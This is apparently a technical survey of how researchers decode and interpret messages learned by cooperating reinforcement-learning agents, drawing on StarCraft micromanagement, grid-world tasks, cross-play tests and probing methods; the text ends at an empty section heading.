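# Interpretability of Learned Communication in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

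## Cooperating agents that learn to send messages

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a team of software agents by trial and error. The agents act in a shared environment and receive a single team reward, and a training algorithm adjusts their neural networks to increase it. Designers often let the agents send each other vectors or symbols, and training determines what these mean. The messages can help the team a great deal even if people can't understand them. Interpretability research tries to translate them into a readable form, most often an estimate of where things are in the environment, and to determine how far to trust the translation. Most of the evidence comes from simulated games and grid worlds.

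*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in the computer game StarCraft II called 1o_10b_vs_1r. One Overseer and ten Banelings fight one Roach. The Overseer is a flying scout that cannot attack, and the Banelings are ground units that blow themselves up. The Overseer and the Roach start together at a random point on a map full of cliffs, and the Banelings are scattered over the rest. The team wins if the Banelings kill the Roach, but most of them cannot see it. According to Wang and colleagues, the solution that needs the least communication is for the Banelings to keep silent while the Overseer encodes its own position and sends it to them.

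Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, measured how much that information helps, in a version where the Overseer and the Roach start in one of the map's four corners. Over 20,000 battles, a team with no communication channel won 62.6%. The same learner won 96.6% when each agent also received the simulator's full description of the map. Two systems in which the Overseer had to learn what to send won 88.9% and 91.0%. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in more than their messages, but learned messages seem to recover about four-fifths of the wins lost to limited sight.

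### The formal setting

The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In words, it is a team with one shared reward whose members each see only part of the state. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$G=\langle I,S,A,P,R,\Omega,O,n,\gamma\rangle .$$

Here $I$ is the set of $n$ agents and $S$ the set of states. A state $s$ is the true description of the world, which in the example includes the position and health of all twelve units. At each time step, agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i=O(s,i)$ from the set $\Omega$ and picks an action $a_i$ from $A$. The joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads to a new state with probability $P(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a})$ and earns the whole team the reward $r=R(s,\mathbf{a})$. The discount factor $\gamma\in[0,1)$ makes later rewards count for less. One observation rarely determines the state, so each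 agent acts on its history $\tau_i$ of observations and actions. A recurrent network usually compresses that history into an internal vector called the agent's hidden state, which is distinct from the world state $s$. The aim of training is to find the policies, or rules for choosing actions, that maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$.

To model communication, Yu and colleagues add a set $\mathcal{C}$ of possible messages. The policy becomes $\pi(a_i\mid\tau_i,c_i^{in})$, where $c_i^{in}$ contains the messages agent $i$ has received from teammates within range. A message affects the world only if it changes what a receiver does.

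Most of these systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. For agents that do not communicate, *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) states that the learning algorithm may use every agent's history and the full state, while each finished policy may use only its own agent's history. With a channel, the finished policy may also use the messages that arrive. This scheme matters for interpretability because the simulator provides the true state during training. Researchers can use it to train and then score a decoder, a network that estimates the state from a message or an agent's internal vector. The true state is no longer available when the team operates outside the simulator.

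### How training shapes a message

Take the Overseer and one Baneling. The Overseer's network reads its history and outputs a message $m$ alongside its action. The Baneling's network takes $m$ as an extra input and outputs an action of its own. The battle moves on, a reward arrives, and the algorithm compares it with what the networks had predicted. In systems that learn action values (estimates $Q$ of the return that follows an action), the error is

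$$\left[r+\gamma\max_{\mathbf{a}'}Q_{tot}(\tau',\mathbf{a}')-Q_{tot}(\tau,\mathbf{a})\right]^2 .$$

Reducing this error changes the Baneling's weights, and so its response to $m$. The Overseer's weights must also change for $m$ to carry useful information. The algorithm can treat sending $m$ as another action and reinforce it when reward follows. Alternatively, it can backpropagate the error through the Baneling's network and across the channel, and shift $m$ in the direction that reduces the error.

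Neither route ties $m$ to anything a person would recognise. In a toy problem from Wang and colleagues, two agents walk along separate corridors and win only if they reach a shared goal at the same moment. In one episode after training, the first agent to get next to the goal stops there and repeatedly sends the number 5.24 until the other agent signals that it has arrived too. The number works because both networks adapted to it together. Presumably another training run could have produced a different number.

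### Designs from 2016 onwards

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) presents two designs, one for each route. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent estimates the value of every possible message, as it does for every movement, and usually sends the one with the highest estimate. A useful message brings no reward until the receiver knows how to act on it, so the sender stops sending it. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), agents pass real numbers during training so the receiver's error can flow back to the sender. The training procedure adds noise to these numbers, which pushes them towards two well-separated values, and at execution a threshold at zero turns each number into a single bit.

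Foerster and colleagues explain the advantage of DIAL with a game in which two agents each hold a random bit and the right action depends on both. Until the receiver can read the messages, every message earns the sender an average reward of zero, so RIAL has nothing to learn from. DIAL's gradient also depends on the receiver's bit and action, and does not cancel out. Foerster and colleagues also tested both designs on a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only by switching a light on or off. Both found an optimal strategy with three prisoners, but with four, RIAL did no better than agents without communication unless all agents shared one network.

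CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced in the same month, drops discrete symbols altogether. Each agent broadcasts its hidden state $h$, and each receives the average over the others:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}h_{j'} ,$$

where $J$ is the number of agents. In one test, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement pulled distinct levers 94% of the time, against 59% for agents without a channel. The average copes with a team of any size, but it has no label for who contributed what.

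IC3Net added a gate, a small network that controls whether an agent sends anything at a given step. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) multiply each hidden state by a gate value $g$ of 0 or 1 before averaging, and give each agent its own reward. Competing agents stop sending once they have reached the target. Cooperating agents keep the gate open almost all the time, and Singh and colleagues suggest fixing it at 1 for them. In a setting where agents neither gained nor lost by communicating, a version with the gate fixed open took 50.2 steps, against 52.4 for full IC3Net and 76.5 for CommNet, so individual rewards account for most of the improvement over CommNet. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises the gate as a black box that learns from reward alone, and proposes one that responds to disagreement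 between the agents' beliefs.

With TarMAC, Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, changed how a receiver combines what it hears. Each message has two parts, a signature $k_i$ that describes whom it might concern and a value $v_i$ that holds the content. The receiver produces a query $q_j$ and weights the incoming values by how well their signatures match it:

$$\alpha_{ji}=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad c_j=\sum_i\alpha_{ji}v_i ,$$

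where $d_k$ is the length of the signature. In a grid of coloured shapes, an agent looking for blue began to attend to a teammate as the teammate passed over a blue cell. Das and colleagues call the learned strategies interpretable, and in one sense they are, since anyone can inspect the weights and see which agent attends to which. The weights do not reveal what $v_i$ contains. Das and colleagues infer that it held the teammate's coordinates.

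QMIX has no messages at all, but several communicating systems build on it. Rashid and colleagues give each agent a value function $Q_a$ over its own history and actions, and a mixing network combines these into a team value $Q_{tot}$ under the constraint

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a}\geq 0\quad\text{for every agent } a .$$

Because the team value can never fall when one agent's value rises, each agent can pick its own best action and the joint choice is still the best one under $Q_{tot}$. The full state determines the weights of the mixing network, which is needed only during training. To add communication, a designer feeds the incoming message into $Q_a$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Wang and colleagues do this, as do Yu and colleagues and, more recently, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

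Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe this family of methods with one template: encode the hidden state as a message, choose which agents to connect, aggregate the messages received, then act. Gates and attention make the choice of connections easier to inspect, but the encoding step, which determines what a message contains, is as opaque in TarMAC as it was in CommNet. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared 29 publications and concluded that the best choice of method depends on the problem.

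### The two usual test beds

Most of the StarCraft experiments use a benchmark from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), called SMAC. It leaves out the economic side of the game and keeps micromanagement, the control of individual units in a fight. Each friendly unit has its own agent, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. By default, an agent sees to a distance of 9 and shoots to a distance of 6, according to *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For each unit in sight, the observation lists distance, relative coordinates, health, shield and type. The coordinates are egocentric, meaning they are measured from the agent's own position, so two agents looking at the same unit get different coordinates for it. An agent can move in four directions, stop, attack a particular enemy, or do nothing if dead. In the version that Wang and colleagues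 use, the team earns reward for damage, with a bonus of 10 for each kill and 200 for victory.

The original benchmark has 14 scenarios and, as *SMACv2* (2022) notes, no explicit communication channel at test time. Researchers who study messages add one and choose or build maps that call for communication. Wang and colleagues cut the sight range from 9 to 2 and added 1o_10b_vs_1r and the similar 1o_2r_vs_4r, where an Overseer must guide two Roaches to four enemies. They also kept 3s_vs_5z, in which three Stalkers must alternately shoot at and retreat from five slower Zealots. That fight depends more on timing and positioning than on finding the enemy. *MUTE* (2026) still uses both Overseer maps.

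*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) points out that SMAC's observations contain no noise and its battles start in much the same way each time. A decoder meant to read the state from a message could therefore score well by learning the usual course of a battle and using little of the message. This is less likely on maps with random starting positions, such as 1o_10b_vs_1r.

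Predator-prey is much simpler. In the version from Singh and colleagues, several predators search a square grid for a prey that does not move. The grid measures 5, 10 or 20 cells a side, and a predator with a vision of 1 sees only the cells around it. A predator is penalized 0.05 for each step until it reaches the prey. From then on, in the cooperative setting, it receives 0.05 times the number of predators already there, so it benefits from helping the others reach the prey. In the mixed setting, which lacks that bonus, three predators on the smallest grid needed 8.9 steps with IC3Net and 16.5 without communication. The hidden part of the world consists of a few grid positions, so it is easy to check whether a message contains them. For the same reason, success here is weak evidence of success in harder settings.

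### What "interpretable" can mean

A claim that learned messages are interpretable can mean that the state can be recovered from the message, that the receiver acts on that content, or that a person can use the result.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) draws a closely related distinction between positive signaling, where a message depends statistically on what the sender observes or does, and positive listening, where the message changes the receiver's behaviour. Recovering the state requires more than positive signaling, since a message can depend on an observation and still leave out most of it.

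Their experiment shows that agents can send informative messages that receivers mostly ignore. Two agents played simple matrix games with random payoffs and could exchange a symbol before acting. The symbols carried information about the sender's next action, with mutual information of 0.202 in the smallest games. When Lowe and colleagues replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other player, throughout training, the mutual information between the original symbol and the sender's action was still 0.198. In 89% of the smallest games, and nearly all of the largest, changing the symbol had almost no effect on what the receiver did. The symbols were informative because actions and messages shared the same inner layers, so the messages picked up traces of the intended action. With separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028. These players had partly conflicting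 interests, and Lowe and colleagues do not claim that the failure is common, but it shows that being able to decode a message is not enough to conclude that the team relies on it.

*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening in predator-prey by training a classifier to predict an agent's action from the messages it received. But the classifier could also score well if sender and receiver were reacting to the same thing. Lowe and colleagues recommend instead changing the message while holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the action changes.

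A separate question is whether a person can use the result. Lowe and colleagues mention fault detection, performance assessment and trust as reasons for people to monitor agents' messages. Yu and colleagues decode messages into a common operational picture, a shared estimate of the position and condition of all friendly and enemy units, and describe it as interpretable by human operators. They support this with a reconstruction error and an example map, which are mainly evidence about whether the state can be recovered. An operator would also need to know when the picture is wrong, since a decoder that usually places the Roach correctly will still misplace it in some battles.

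## What messages trained only for reward contain

A decoder can locate the Roach only if the Overseer's messages contain its position, and rewarding the agents for winning does not guarantee that the messages will. A code that leads the Banelings to the right actions gets the same reward whether or not it describes the battlefield.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) responded to several papers that had reported readable languages emerging from reward alone. In its game, one agent sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, for 64 objects in total. The other agent has to name two of these attributes, and only it knows which two. The two agents exchange symbols over two rounds. They reached 100% accuracy on the training objects in every version of the game, but their codes differed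 greatly between versions. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both stood for a filled red triangle. On new objects, the team got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for questions and twelve for answers, enough for one per attribute and one per value. The agents still didn't use them as words, and the meaning of an answer changed with the round and the question. Symbols acquired stable meanings only when the answering agent had four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%. The agents could have used a readable code from the start, but it earned no more reward in training than the unreadable ones.

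### The best message under a bit limit

Suppose a Roach is either north or south of a Baneling, and either at full health or slightly hurt, with all four combinations equally likely. The Overseer sees both the Roach's position and its health. One explosion kills the Roach in either condition, so the Baneling only needs to know which way to go. The Overseer can therefore send the same message when the Roach is to the north, whether it is healthy or hurt.

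If the Overseer can send only one bit, it can report either the direction or the Roach's health. The two codes describe the state equally well, because a decoder would name the exact state half the time with either one. But reporting the direction sends the Baneling the right way every time, while reporting the health helps no more than sending nothing. A decoder trained on the direction code could only guess at the Roach's health.

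Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, prove a general version of this for Dec-POMDPs in which each message has a limited number of bits. Their result concerns the receiver's advantage, which is how much better or worse each action is than what the receiver would otherwise expect to earn. Let $\tau$ be the sender's history, $m$ its message and $U$ any randomness the agents share. Let $\Psi$ summarise two things about $\tau$: what it implies about the receiver's own history, and what each possible response would earn. Wherever the bit limit is costly, an optimal message satisfies

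$$I(\tau;m\mid\Psi,U)=0 ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In words, once $\Psi$ is known, the message reveals nothing more about what the sender saw.

The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal message revealed anything beyond $\Psi$, the sender could instead draw its message at random using $\Psi$ alone, in the same proportions as before. The receiver would face the same situation and earn the same reward from a message that carried less information, so the original message could not have been optimal.

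Chauhan and Bera computed exact values for a family of very small problems. The descriptive code that best reconstructed the state earned 0.9064, while the best possible code earned 1.0. Communication as a whole was worth 0.20 in these problems, so the descriptive code wasted 0.0936, or 47% of that value. The percentage is specific to these problems, and a descriptive code would waste nothing in a task where the receiver needs every detail of the state.

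Mostaani, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Based Information Compression for Multi-Agent Communication Problems with Channel Rate Constraints*, had already used a similar idea to design messages. Two agents on an 8-by-8 grid must enter a goal cell at the same moment. Each knows only its own position and can send two bits per step. The method first solves the task with a central controller that sees both agents, which gives every position a value. It then sorts the 64 positions into four groups of similar value and assigns each group a message. The team came within 1% of the central controller's performance. A scheme that grouped positions by similarity and one that learned messages and movements together from reward both fell 20% to 30% short. With only one bit per step, however, grouping by value did worse than both. Cells on opposite sides of the goal can have the same value and so share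 a message, and a decoder that averaged over them might place the agent on the goal itself.

Mostaani and colleagues computed their messages, but trained networks can also learn to send little more than the receiver needs. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) showed a sender an eight-bit number and a receiver the last $k$ bits of it. The receiver had to output the whole number. In runs that learned the game, the messages carried little more than the $8-k$ missing bits, although the sender always saw all eight. However, when the receiver already had the whole number, the messages carried a good deal of information, and shuffling them made no difference to the result, much as in the matrix games of Lowe and colleagues. Messages also carried more unneeded information when training made the channel less discrete. Real-valued vectors like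 CommNet's may therefore contain much that no receiver uses.

Reward alone can also produce messages that do describe the state. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* includes a task of this kind, in which agent $i$ must choose the action

$$a=(s_j+c_i+t)\bmod 3 .$$

Here $s_j$ is its partner's private state, $c_i$ is a number that only agent $i$ sees, and $t$ is the time step. The partner can't work out the right action without knowing $c_i$, so it is most useful for it to send $s_j$ itself. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), messages raised accuracy on this action from 0.333, which is chance, to 0.911. The Overseer is in a similar position because its ten Banelings stand in different places, so one set of map coordinates is useful to all of them while a single direction is not. Decoding should work best in tasks like these, where receivers combine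 the message with something only they know.

### What learned two-bit codes carried

Chauhan and Bera also examined learned codes in a simulation with a flying observer and a ground vehicle. The observer sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and the vehicle has to drive there but cannot sense the goal from more than 0.7 metres away. At every step, the observer sends one of four symbols (two bits). Over 25 training runs, the vehicle reached the goal in 98.3% of episodes on average.

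To find out what the symbols meant, Chauhan and Bera built the best lookup table from symbols to each candidate meaning. They scored each table by its lift, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Lift was highest for the goal's sector (0.176) and the bearing the vehicle needed to steer (0.167). It was lower for whether to turn left or right (0.058) and close to zero for distance (0.021) and elapsed time (0.011). The symbols carried no detectable information about whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way.

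Chauhan and Bera expected from the theory that the code would follow steering and not the sector label. They describe the mixture they found as consistent with the theorem, but it is weaker support than the predicted result would have been. The test also can't fully separate the two meanings, since the bearing depends partly on which sector holds the goal.

A decoder fitted and tested within one run predicted the sector correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. This gain is small, given that the team almost always reaches the goal. One reason may be that the vehicle receives a new symbol at every step and can keep correcting its course, while the decoder uses only one symbol.

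### Codes from different training runs

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to test whether messages learned in one run work in another. Chauhan and Bera tried all 600 ordered pairings of their 25 runs on the same driving task. The success rate fell from 98.0% with the original partner to 14.4% with a partner from another run. A scripted vehicle that drives to a sector without receiving any message succeeds 24.2% of the time, so the vehicle did worse with messages from another run than it would have by guessing.

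Chauhan and Bera tested whether the runs had learned the same code with the symbols swapped. Another of their theorems gives conditions under which all optimal codes are equivalent in this way, although the swap may vary with what both agents already know. They searched for the relabelling that best translated one run's symbols into another's. A single relabelling recovered 17.3% of the lost success, and one that varied with context recovered 14.7%. A shuffled control, which should have destroyed any real correspondence, still recovered 8.6%. With 95% confidence, the best relabelling leaves at least 77% of the lost success unrecovered.

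This does not refute the theorem, which concerns optimal codes, because training may not find one. Two of the four contexts also almost never occurred, leaving too little data to fit a relabelling for them.

On this task, decoders trained on one run did not work on others, even after the symbols were relabelled. They predicted the sector with 53.5% accuracy within their own run, but only 27.1% on other runs and 41.6% after relabelling, both below the 44.5% from always guessing the most common sector. Relabelling would have been enough if the runs differed only in their choice of symbols. Anyone who retrains the agents therefore has to fit a new decoder, which again requires the true state.

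The modular-arithmetic task gave the same result with a simpler code. When an agent received a symbol from its own partner, the probability it assigned to the correct state rose from 0.334 to 0.803. Across 90 pairings of agents from different runs, the average gain from messages was 0.001, and the gain was negative in 51 pairings. According to *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, no two of the ten runs produced the same mapping from symbols to states.

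Two agents can communicate successfully while using different signals for the same state, so interpreting even one pair may require a separate dictionary for each agent. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained pairs on a game with two states and two actions, in which agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender never sees which action the receiver takes, and neither knows in advance which action suits which state. Pairs learned to earn the maximum reward, but the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal only 49% of the time. Agent A can use one signal for red while agent B uses the opposite one, and both succeed as long as each has learned to respond to the other. When three agents all interacted, the figure rose to 98%, because C has to understand both A and B, so A and B must use the same signals. More partners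 can give a team a shared code, though separate teams may still settle on different ones.

Designers can make separate training runs more likely to settle on the same code by making messages less arbitrary. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) did this by making some messages take more energy to send than others and some meanings occur more often than others. Together, these two differences can leave a single best code, presumably because the most common meanings should get the messages that take the least energy.

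Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, replaced symbols with drawings. A sender sees an image and draws a few strokes, and a receiver has to pick a matching image out of ten. With handwritten digits, receivers picked the right image 22.9% of the time when the sender came from another group and had trained alone, against 10% by chance. With groups of 256 agents, they succeeded 89.8% of the time across groups, close to the 95% they achieved within their own group. Larger groups produced drawings that resembled the images more closely, which gave separate groups something in common. The drawings were still highly abstract to the human eye, so being understood by other groups did not make them readable to people. The task was a matching game, and agents that have to act over many steps may behave differently.

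### When training finds no code

The agents in the driving task at least learned a code that worked. Chauhan and Bera found that agents often fail to learn one when two robot arms carry a bar to one of four targets. Only one arm's agent sees the target, and the other receives no information about the bar's position or its partner's hand. In the table, the scripted sender reports the target by a fixed rule, and the learned sender has the same two bits per step.

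| Sender | Mean success over 25 runs |
|---|---|
| Scripted, 2 bits | 0.936 |
| Learned, 2 bits | 0.562 |
| Silent | 0.494 |

The difference between the learned sender and silence could be due to chance ($p=0.400$). The scripted sender shows that two bits are enough, so channel capacity is not the obstacle. RIAL, one of the two 2016 designs, did better, at 0.691, but still fell well short of the scripted sender.

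Chauhan and Bera then started the learned sender with a partner that had already learned to respond to the scripted sender's messages. Success rose to 0.857. The learned channel can therefore represent a good code and keep it through further training. They conclude that the difficulty lies in discovering one. RIAL's senders face the same difficulty when their receivers have not yet learned to respond. However, the agents in this test also inherited trained movement skills and had twice as much training in total, so a longer run from scratch might also have found a code.

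Chauhan and Bera list further limits. All their results come from three similar simulated tasks and one family of training algorithms, PPO, with 15 million steps per run. A variant in which the agents shared a critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, did no better (0.531). In the third task, two humanoids carried a box by fixed handles, and even silent teams succeeded 99.9% of the time because each humanoid could sense the other's actions through the box.

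A decoder can fail because the messages contain nothing useful, or because they contain useful information in a code that is hard to read. Comparing the team's success with and without the channel helps to distinguish the two cases.

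## Decoding messages after training

If a team does better with its channel than without it, its messages must contain something useful, even if nobody can read them. Researchers have tried several methods of decoding such messages without changing the agents. The methods differ mainly in what the analyst needs besides the messages, such as transcripts of people playing the same game, a model of how the agents act, or the true state behind each message.

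### Translation by matching beliefs

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, sought to translate message vectors, which they call neuralese, into short English phrases. They had no examples of correct translations to learn from, so they treat a message and a phrase as equivalent if both would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation. Matching a message to what a person would say in the same situation could give the wrong translation, because the person might choose to report something else.

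Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes and $x_b$ what the listener observes. A listener who receives $z$ and reasons by Bayes' rule arrives at the belief

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)=\frac{p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'}p(z\mid x_a')\,p(x_a',x_b)} .$$

In words, the listener weights every situation the speaker could be in by how likely the speaker would be to send $z$ there. The translation of an agent's message $z_r$ is the human phrase $z_h$ that produces the most similar belief:

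$$tr(z_r)=\arg\min_{z_h}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z_r,X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z_h,X_b)\big)\right].$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when two beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The average is over situations in which the message and the phrase are likely to occur, and Andreas and colleagues estimate it from a sample.

The method requires an estimate of how likely each message is in each situation. A second network learns this for the agents by imitating their messages, while the estimate for people comes from transcripts of human games. The output is always a phrase from a fixed list, so the method can't express anything that the human players never mentioned.

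Matching beliefs can give a different translation from matching behaviour. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, one language has a name for each of three shapes, while another has only the words *few* and *many*, which describe the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever that corresponds to the shape's size. The word for hexagon is closest in meaning to *many*, but only *few* makes the listener pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues choose *many* because they want people to form true beliefs about what the agents are doing.

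In a simplified game with a single message and rewards between 0 and 1, a listener that acts optimally on its belief provably loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward from using the translation, where $D$ is the divergence between the message and its translation. The loss is at most 0.2 when $D=0.02$, but when $D=0.5$ the bound reaches 1, which is already the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

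To test the translations, Andreas and colleagues gave a model of a human listener the translated phrase and two possible situations, and asked which one the speaker had been in. The model agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games. The "most frequent phrase" column shows results for a simpler method, which picks the phrase people use most often in the situations where the agent sends the message.

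| Game | Random phrase | Most frequent phrase | Matching beliefs | Human speaker, no translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming colours | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Describing birds | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Driving | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The driving game is the closest to reading positions on a battlefield, and its translations were the worst. In the game, two cars that cannot see each other must cross an 8-by-8 road map without colliding. An agent trained on the game picked the right situation from the original messages 85% of the time, so the messages contained the information and the translation lost most of it. This may be partly because the human data came from 282 games in which players could send at most three words at a time.

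In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated agents' messages into English without transcripts of people playing the agents' game. They trained pairs of agents on a game in which the receiver must pick out the photograph that the sender saw. Each message was a string of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. They then trained a language model to translate in both directions between the messages and English, using photo captions that were not matched to the messages. The English translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 against real captions of the same photographs on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100. A random baseline scored 0.07.

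Levy and colleagues report that the translations usually name the main objects but miss finer details. The improvement was much smaller on a measure that compares the text with the photograph itself (0.176 to 0.191, against 0.151 for the baseline). Part of the BLEU score may therefore reflect what the model learned about how captions usually look. Results from one training run also did not predict results from another, which is consistent with the cross-play failures on other tasks. To apply the method to StarCraft, an analyst would need a large collection of English descriptions of similar battles.

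### Working back from the receiver's actions

Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, work from the messages and what the receiver did after each one, without human players or a record of the true state. In their test, a speaker sees a goal on a 5-by-5 grid and a listener, which knows only its own position, has to walk there.

Suppose the listener receives a certain message and reaches the goal by moving right, right and up. If it took a shortest path, it cannot have started in the two rightmost columns or the top row, so the goal must be one of the 12 cells in the three rightmost columns and the top four rows. In another episode, the listener receives the same message and reaches the goal by moving left and down. The goal then cannot be in the rightmost column or the top row, and only 6 cells are consistent with both episodes. Enough episodes may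 narrow the possible goals for this message to a single cell.

Listing every possibility becomes impractical in larger worlds, so Cope and McBurney train networks to make the same inference. They first train a policy that sees the whole state and chooses the listener's moves, and a transition model that predicts the next state from the current state and a move. On this grid, the transition model was always right. They then train the decoder:

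1. One network guesses the goal from the message alone.
2. Another guesses the listener's starting cell from the message and the recorded moves.
3. The transition model applies the recorded moves to the guessed start, which gives a guessed state $\hat{s}_t$ for every step.
4. The policy $\pi^*$ predicts a move in each guessed state, and training adjusts the two guessing networks to reduce the error

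$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \mathrm{CE}\big(\pi^*(\hat{s}_t),a_t\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the move the listener really made and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the true answer a low probability. A wrong goal leads the policy to predict wrong moves, so the error falls as the guesses improve. Cope and McBurney found that a single network for both guesses does not work. Presumably, if the goal network could see the moves, it could pick any goal that fitted that one episode and ignore the message.

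The decoder located the goal correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing. It gave one fixed answer for each of the 25 goals. Twelve answers were exactly right, twelve were one step away, and one was two steps away.

This test was easy because the messages were synthetic, with one fixed code for each goal, and the recorded moves came from the same policy that the decoder uses to predict them. Agents that learn from reward may move less predictably, and their messages may not refer to a place. If a speaker sent only "go up", no single goal would fit the message. The method is still attractive for a team working outside its simulator, where messages and actions may be recorded but the true state is not.

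### Probes

When the true state is recorded, analysts usually decode messages with a probe, a small model fitted after the agents are trained. They run the trained agents for many episodes and store each message with a fact it might contain, such as which part of the map holds the goal. They then train the probe to predict that fact from the message, keeping the agents' weights fixed, and measure its accuracy on messages that were not used to train it.

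That score means little without a baseline. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, then tried to predict from one agent's hidden state which landmark another agent would end up at. They probed hidden states, not messages, but the same precautions apply. In one training run, an agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its choice almost perfectly by always naming that landmark. The researchers then trained new agents and shuffled the agents' order in every episode, which removed such habits. Probes of the first hidden layer then reached 50% to 70% accuracy, against 33% by chance.

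Matiisen and colleagues also probed the agent's raw observation, which gave lower accuracy than probing the hidden layer, even though the hidden layer is computed from the observation and cannot contain more information about the other agents. Their probe was linear, so it could only take weighted sums of its inputs, and the hidden layer held the information in a form that such a probe can recover. A low score from a simple probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

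The test messages should also come from different episodes than the training messages. Matiisen and colleagues did this by holding out a quarter of their 4,000 episodes. If a Roach stays in place, the Overseer's messages at consecutive steps may be almost identical, and the correct answer is the same for both. A probe trained on one and tested on the other can then score well by recognising the battle.

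Lo, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, probed messages in a game called Find-Goal. Three agents search a 15-by-15 grid with obstacles, and each sees only the 3-by-3 patch around itself. Each message consists of four numbers. They compared four ways of training the messages. DIAL, the 2016 design, relies on reward. PL adds a term that encourages agents to respond to messages, and AEComm trains each message to preserve the sender's observation. Their own method, CACL, trains messages without reward, by making them more alike if they were sent within five steps of each other in the same episode and less like messages from other episodes.

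One probe predicted whether the sender could see the goal. Another used only messages from senders that could see the goal, and predicted which of five regions the goal was in (the four corners and the middle).

| Probe | Chance | DIAL | PL | AEComm | CACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in sight, two layers | 50% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Goal in sight, one layer | 50% | 94.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 87.7% |
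| Region of goal, two layers | 20% | 68.2% | 78.3% | 76.1% | 91.3% |
| Region of goal, one layer | 20% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 48.2% | 79.2% |

Probes predicted the goal's region from DIAL's messages well above chance, even though DIAL doesn't train messages to describe anything. They predicted it much more reliably from CACL's messages, probably because CACL's loss makes messages within an episode similar, which favours information that stays constant, such as the goal's location. The two-layer probe is a better guide to what teammates could learn from the messages, since Lo and colleagues gave it the same depth as the network agents use to read them.

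These scores may be too high. The probes used messages from only 30 episodes per method, and Lo and colleagues describe a random 70/30 split of samples, which would put messages from the same episode in both the training and test sets. This could raise CACL's scores more than the others', because its training makes messages from the same episode similar. Another of their measurements does not depend on the split. As the goal moved away from one corner of the grid, CACL's messages became steadily less similar to those sent when the goal was in that corner, while AEComm's showed no such trend. Still, five regions of a grid give much less detail than a map showing every unit.

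### Rules for discrete messages

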